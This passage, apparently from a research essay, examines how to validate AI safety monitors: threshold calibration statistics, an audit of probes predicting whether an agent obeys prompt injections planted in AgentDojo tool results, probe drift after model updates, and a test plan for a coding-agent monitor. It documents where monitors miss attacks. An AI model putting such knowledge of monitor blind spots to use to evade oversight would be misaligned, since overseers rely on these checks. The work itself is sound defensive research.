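This threshold could still be too low, if all *m* cases happened to have unusually low scores. Let *t* be the score that exactly 5 percent of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold is below *t* only if every one of the *m* cases scored below *t*, and the probability of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself *m* times. To have 95 percent confidence in the limit, the operator needs

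0.95^*m* ≤ 0.05, which means *m* ≥ log 0.05/log 0.95 = 58.4

The minimum is 59 harmless cases. The same calculation gives 29 for a 10 percent limit, 299 for a 1 percent limit, and 2,995 for a 0.1 percent limit, about the level a large chat service would want. Fifty-nine steps from one agent run don't count as 59 cases, because they aren't independent.

With the minimum number of harmless cases, the operator has to set the threshold at the highest harmless score, where the monitor may miss most attacks. More cases allow a lower threshold. For a 5 percent limit, the operator can use the second-highest score with 100 harmless cases and the twelfth-highest with 372. The operator needs a separate set of harmful cases to show that the monitor catches anything.

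The operator also has to use cases that the probe wasn't trained on. Raghav set a threshold on the probe's training runs, aiming to flag 5 percent of those that ended harmlessly. On new runs, it flagged 29 percent.

### Gao's audit

Gao's main experiment uses AgentDojo with a Qwen2.5-7B agent. The monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool result, just after the agent has read that result. The agent attempts each case ten times, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counts against the monitor for the whole case. In the test, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

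The other tasks are recognising high-stakes prompts, with data from McKenzie and colleagues, predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, and predicting failures of a web agent. The text detectors look at word patterns, and for refusals and AgentDojo they also use predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. These are the results for three of the four tasks, with thresholds that Gao set in advance for limits of 5 and 10 percent:

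| Task | Monitor reads | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
| High-stakes prompts | text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| Refusals | text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
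| AgentDojo | text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo | last-token activation | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo | text and last-token activation | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo | average activation | 0.922 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The last row has the most striking gap, between an AUROC of 0.92 and a detection rate of zero out of 38. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection rate is for cases with up to ten attempts, and the threshold has to be above the highest-scoring safe attempt in nearly every case. The other AgentDojo rows use cases for both figures, and their AUROCs are only about 0.80. When Gao repeated the analysis with one attempt per case, the text detector caught 36 percent of unsafe cases at the 5 percent limit, although there were only 14 unsafe cases. An agent that runs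 each task once might therefore be easier to monitor than it appears from this table.

The thresholds for the 10 percent limit failed for a different reason. Gao had enough harmless calibration cases (100), and the calculation put the last-token monitor's false alarm rate below 9 percent with 95 percent confidence. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7 percent, or 14 of 75. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would have been 0.17 percent. The two sets used different user tasks from the same benchmark, and this difference was apparently enough to invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the deployment distribution matches the calibration distribution, so one computed on web text or chat would be even less reliable for an agent.

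On the web-agent benchmark, where the agent works in customer-management software, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. But only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration, and even a 10 percent limit on the false alarm rate requires 29. The procedure therefore set no threshold, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly does not count this as a false alarm rate of zero.

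At the 5 percent limit, adding activations raised the detection rate by 26 percentage points for high-stakes prompts and 11 points for refusals, both well outside the margin of error. At the 10 percent limit, the gain for high-stakes prompts could be due to chance. About a fifth of the test requests for refusals also appeared in the training data, but without them the gain at the 5 percent limit was still 8 points. Neither monitor reached the 80 percent detection rate that Gao required, though an operator who uses a monitor as one check among several might accept 64 percent.

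The audit shows clearly how a test can go wrong, but it covers only one small agent, one layer and one kind of attack on AgentDojo, and it had two fewer unsafe cases than the planned minimum. Gao also doesn't measure how much work it takes to review an alarm. The results don't show how often activation monitors fail in general, and no monitor has yet been shown to pass the procedure.

### Retesting after a change

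A monitor's validation applies only to the model it was tested on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals, then applied the same probes after twelve kinds of model update. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54 percent of comparisons after fine-tuning, but in only 1 to 3 percent after quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusals changed least.

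Small drops in AUROC again hid larger drops in detection at a low false positive rate. For high-stakes prompts, the median AUROC loss across all updates was 0.014, but the share caught at a 1 percent false positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

Probes that degrade after a model update may be easy to repair. Duan ran the old and updated models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the original probe would work on them. All 111 degraded probes in the repair experiment met the lenient standard of recovering half of their lost AUROC, and the typical recovery was close to complete. An operator would still need to check the probe's threshold, because its scores can shift even when the repair restores their ranking. A change of prompt format calls for the same check, since switching an action list from JSON to a numbered list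 weakened Aghzal and colleagues' probe even though the model was unchanged.

Replacing the model altogether is a bigger step, because a probe for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation can't even read one with 2,048. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, get around this by describing each input by its distances to a fixed list of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors. Each distance is an angle:

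distance = arccos((*u*·*v*)/(length of *u* × length of *v*))

where *u* contains the model's activations on the new input, from all layers, and *v* contains those on the anchor. Suppose one model puts a prompt at 30 degrees from a bomb-making request and 80 degrees from a recipe, and another model puts it at 35 and 75. A probe trained on the first pair of numbers can read the second, whatever the size of either model. Moving it to a new model requires running that model on the anchors, but no labels.

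The harder test in the paper changes both the model and the dataset. For predicting the right answers to trivia questions, the average AUROC was 0.861 when both were new, only slightly below the 0.870 when just the dataset was new. Probes that predict whether a solution to a math problem will be correct reached 0.705 on a new model and an easier set of problems. On those same problems, an ordinary probe on its original model reached only 0.630.

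The safety results were weaker. The researchers trained probes to recognise unsafe exchanges using prompts from BeaverTails, a curated collection, then applied them to other models with prompts from Toxic-chat, which come from real users. The AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.796 in the opposite direction. The real conversations were further from the anchors than the curated prompts were, so a large distance to the nearest anchor might indicate that a monitor is unreliable.

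Some transfers failed completely. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probes scored 0.524, barely better than chance, although a probe trained on that model reached 0.785. The new model contained the relevant information, but the old probe couldn't detect it, and the researchers discovered this only because they had labelled examples from the new model. So the method can make a monitor easier to build, but the operator still has to test it. Bakker and Louizos also report larger losses at a 10 percent false positive rate than in AUROC, and leave long inputs and multi-turn conversations for future work.

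### Dictionaries and circuits

These demands fit probes best, because a probe predicts a label and researchers can count its mistakes. A dictionary doesn't predict labels, so the nearest equivalent is to splice it into the model on deployment-like rollouts and compare the rise in loss with that of a second dictionary fitted on similar rollouts. Researchers should measure this separately on template markers, newlines, tool outputs and late positions, where averages have concealed failures. Testing whether the dictionary contains a particular concept requires a separate check, such as comparing its latents with a known refusal direction, and researchers can run that check only for concepts they have already thought of.

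Anyone who uses a latent to detect something is using it as a one-latent probe and should validate it to the same standard as any other detector. Someone who relies on a "living room" latent, for example, can label a few hundred sentences in several languages and check the latent against those labels.

To test a circuit, researchers can use the full model's output as the label. If the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on all 59 of 59 independent prompts, the earlier formula gives 95 percent confidence that the two agree on at least 95 percent of prompts of that kind. Researchers should compare the circuit with random sets of components of the same size and with a new circuit traced on the deployment-like prompts. They also need to choose the faithfulness formula in advance, because averaging in a different order can change a score from 80 percent to 188 percent. In agents, edited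 runs soon diverge from the originals, so for now this test can probably cover only one step at a time.

### Private, rare and long inputs

The best data for validation is usually private. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Their sample therefore presumably contains fewer long documents than OpenAI's traffic as a whole.

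Outside researchers mostly have to use public collections such as WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. When Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts with that much error are still useful for telling common failures from uncommon ones. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set thresholds for two of their classifier systems to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, and on live traffic the systems flagged 0.073 and 0.038 percent. The thresholds therefore kept false alarms below the intended rate, but they were higher than necessary and may have let more attacks through.

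McKenzie and colleagues found that invented conversations can replace some real ones in training. For rare attacks, there may be no alternative. Invented conversations are less suitable for measuring false alarms, because the harmless requests that set off a monitor are often ones that nobody would have thought to invent.

Rare harms are hard to find even with full access. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Reviewers can start with conversations where problems are more likely. OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorates are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. But a rare failure is still rare at twice the rate, and a sample chosen this way overstates how common the problem is unless reviewers correct for the selection.

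Testing on long inputs takes a lot of compute, as training on them did for Kramár and colleagues. A test with 299 harmless sessions of 900,000 tokens each requires processing about 270 million tokens. But the operator needs to run it only once for each version of the model.

### When less is enough

Many researchers would reply that they use dictionaries and circuits to generate hypotheses, not as an alarm, and that later experiments rule out the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI didn't need a certified false positive rate for their "toxic persona" latent, because they confirmed its role by steering the model. Yan and colleagues checked a suspicion about duplicate messages with a keyword search. When a wrong lead takes only an afternoon to rule out, a dictionary fitted on web text is a reasonable place to start.

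The reply is weaker when the search finds nothing. An auditor who searches a dictionary for signs of deception and reports none is also claiming that the dictionary didn't miss any, and no later experiment will correct that claim if it is wrong. The same applies to a probe used as a first filter, so its misses need as much testing as those of any other monitor.

### Moving a harmful-intent probe to a coding agent

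Suppose a company has a probe that detects harmful requests in chat, and wants to use it on a coding agent whose sessions run to 200,000 tokens. A reasonable test would go like this:

1. Write down the claim, for example that the probe flags sessions in which the user wants help attacking someone else's systems. Decide what an alarm does. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a 1 percent false alarm rate means about 100 false alarms for each harmful session, so an alarm should start an automatic second check and not stop the agent.
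2. Rerun recent sessions with the exact model, system prompt and tools that will be in use, on copies of the code. Keep all the sessions from one customer or project on the same side of every split.
3. Have people write harmful sessions, with the request at the start, in the middle or spread over several turns. For each one, write a harmless session that looks similar, such as a company testing its own servers.
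4. Compare the original probe with one refitted on some of these sessions, a text classifier trained on the same sessions, and a language model that reads the log.
5. Take each detector's highest score in every harmless calibration session. For a 1 percent limit with 95 percent confidence, use at least 299 independent sessions that played no part in training, and set the threshold from them before opening the test set.
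6. Run the test once. Report the share of harmful sessions caught and harmless sessions flagged, with the number of cases, separately for short and long sessions, ordinary and security work, and tools that were missing from the training data.
7. Run the probe on live sessions without acting on its alarms, and have reviewers read a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag, within whatever the customers have agreed to.
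8. Repeat steps 5 and 6 after any fine-tuning, new tool or change to the prompt format. If the scores have moved, try realigning the activations before paying for new labels.
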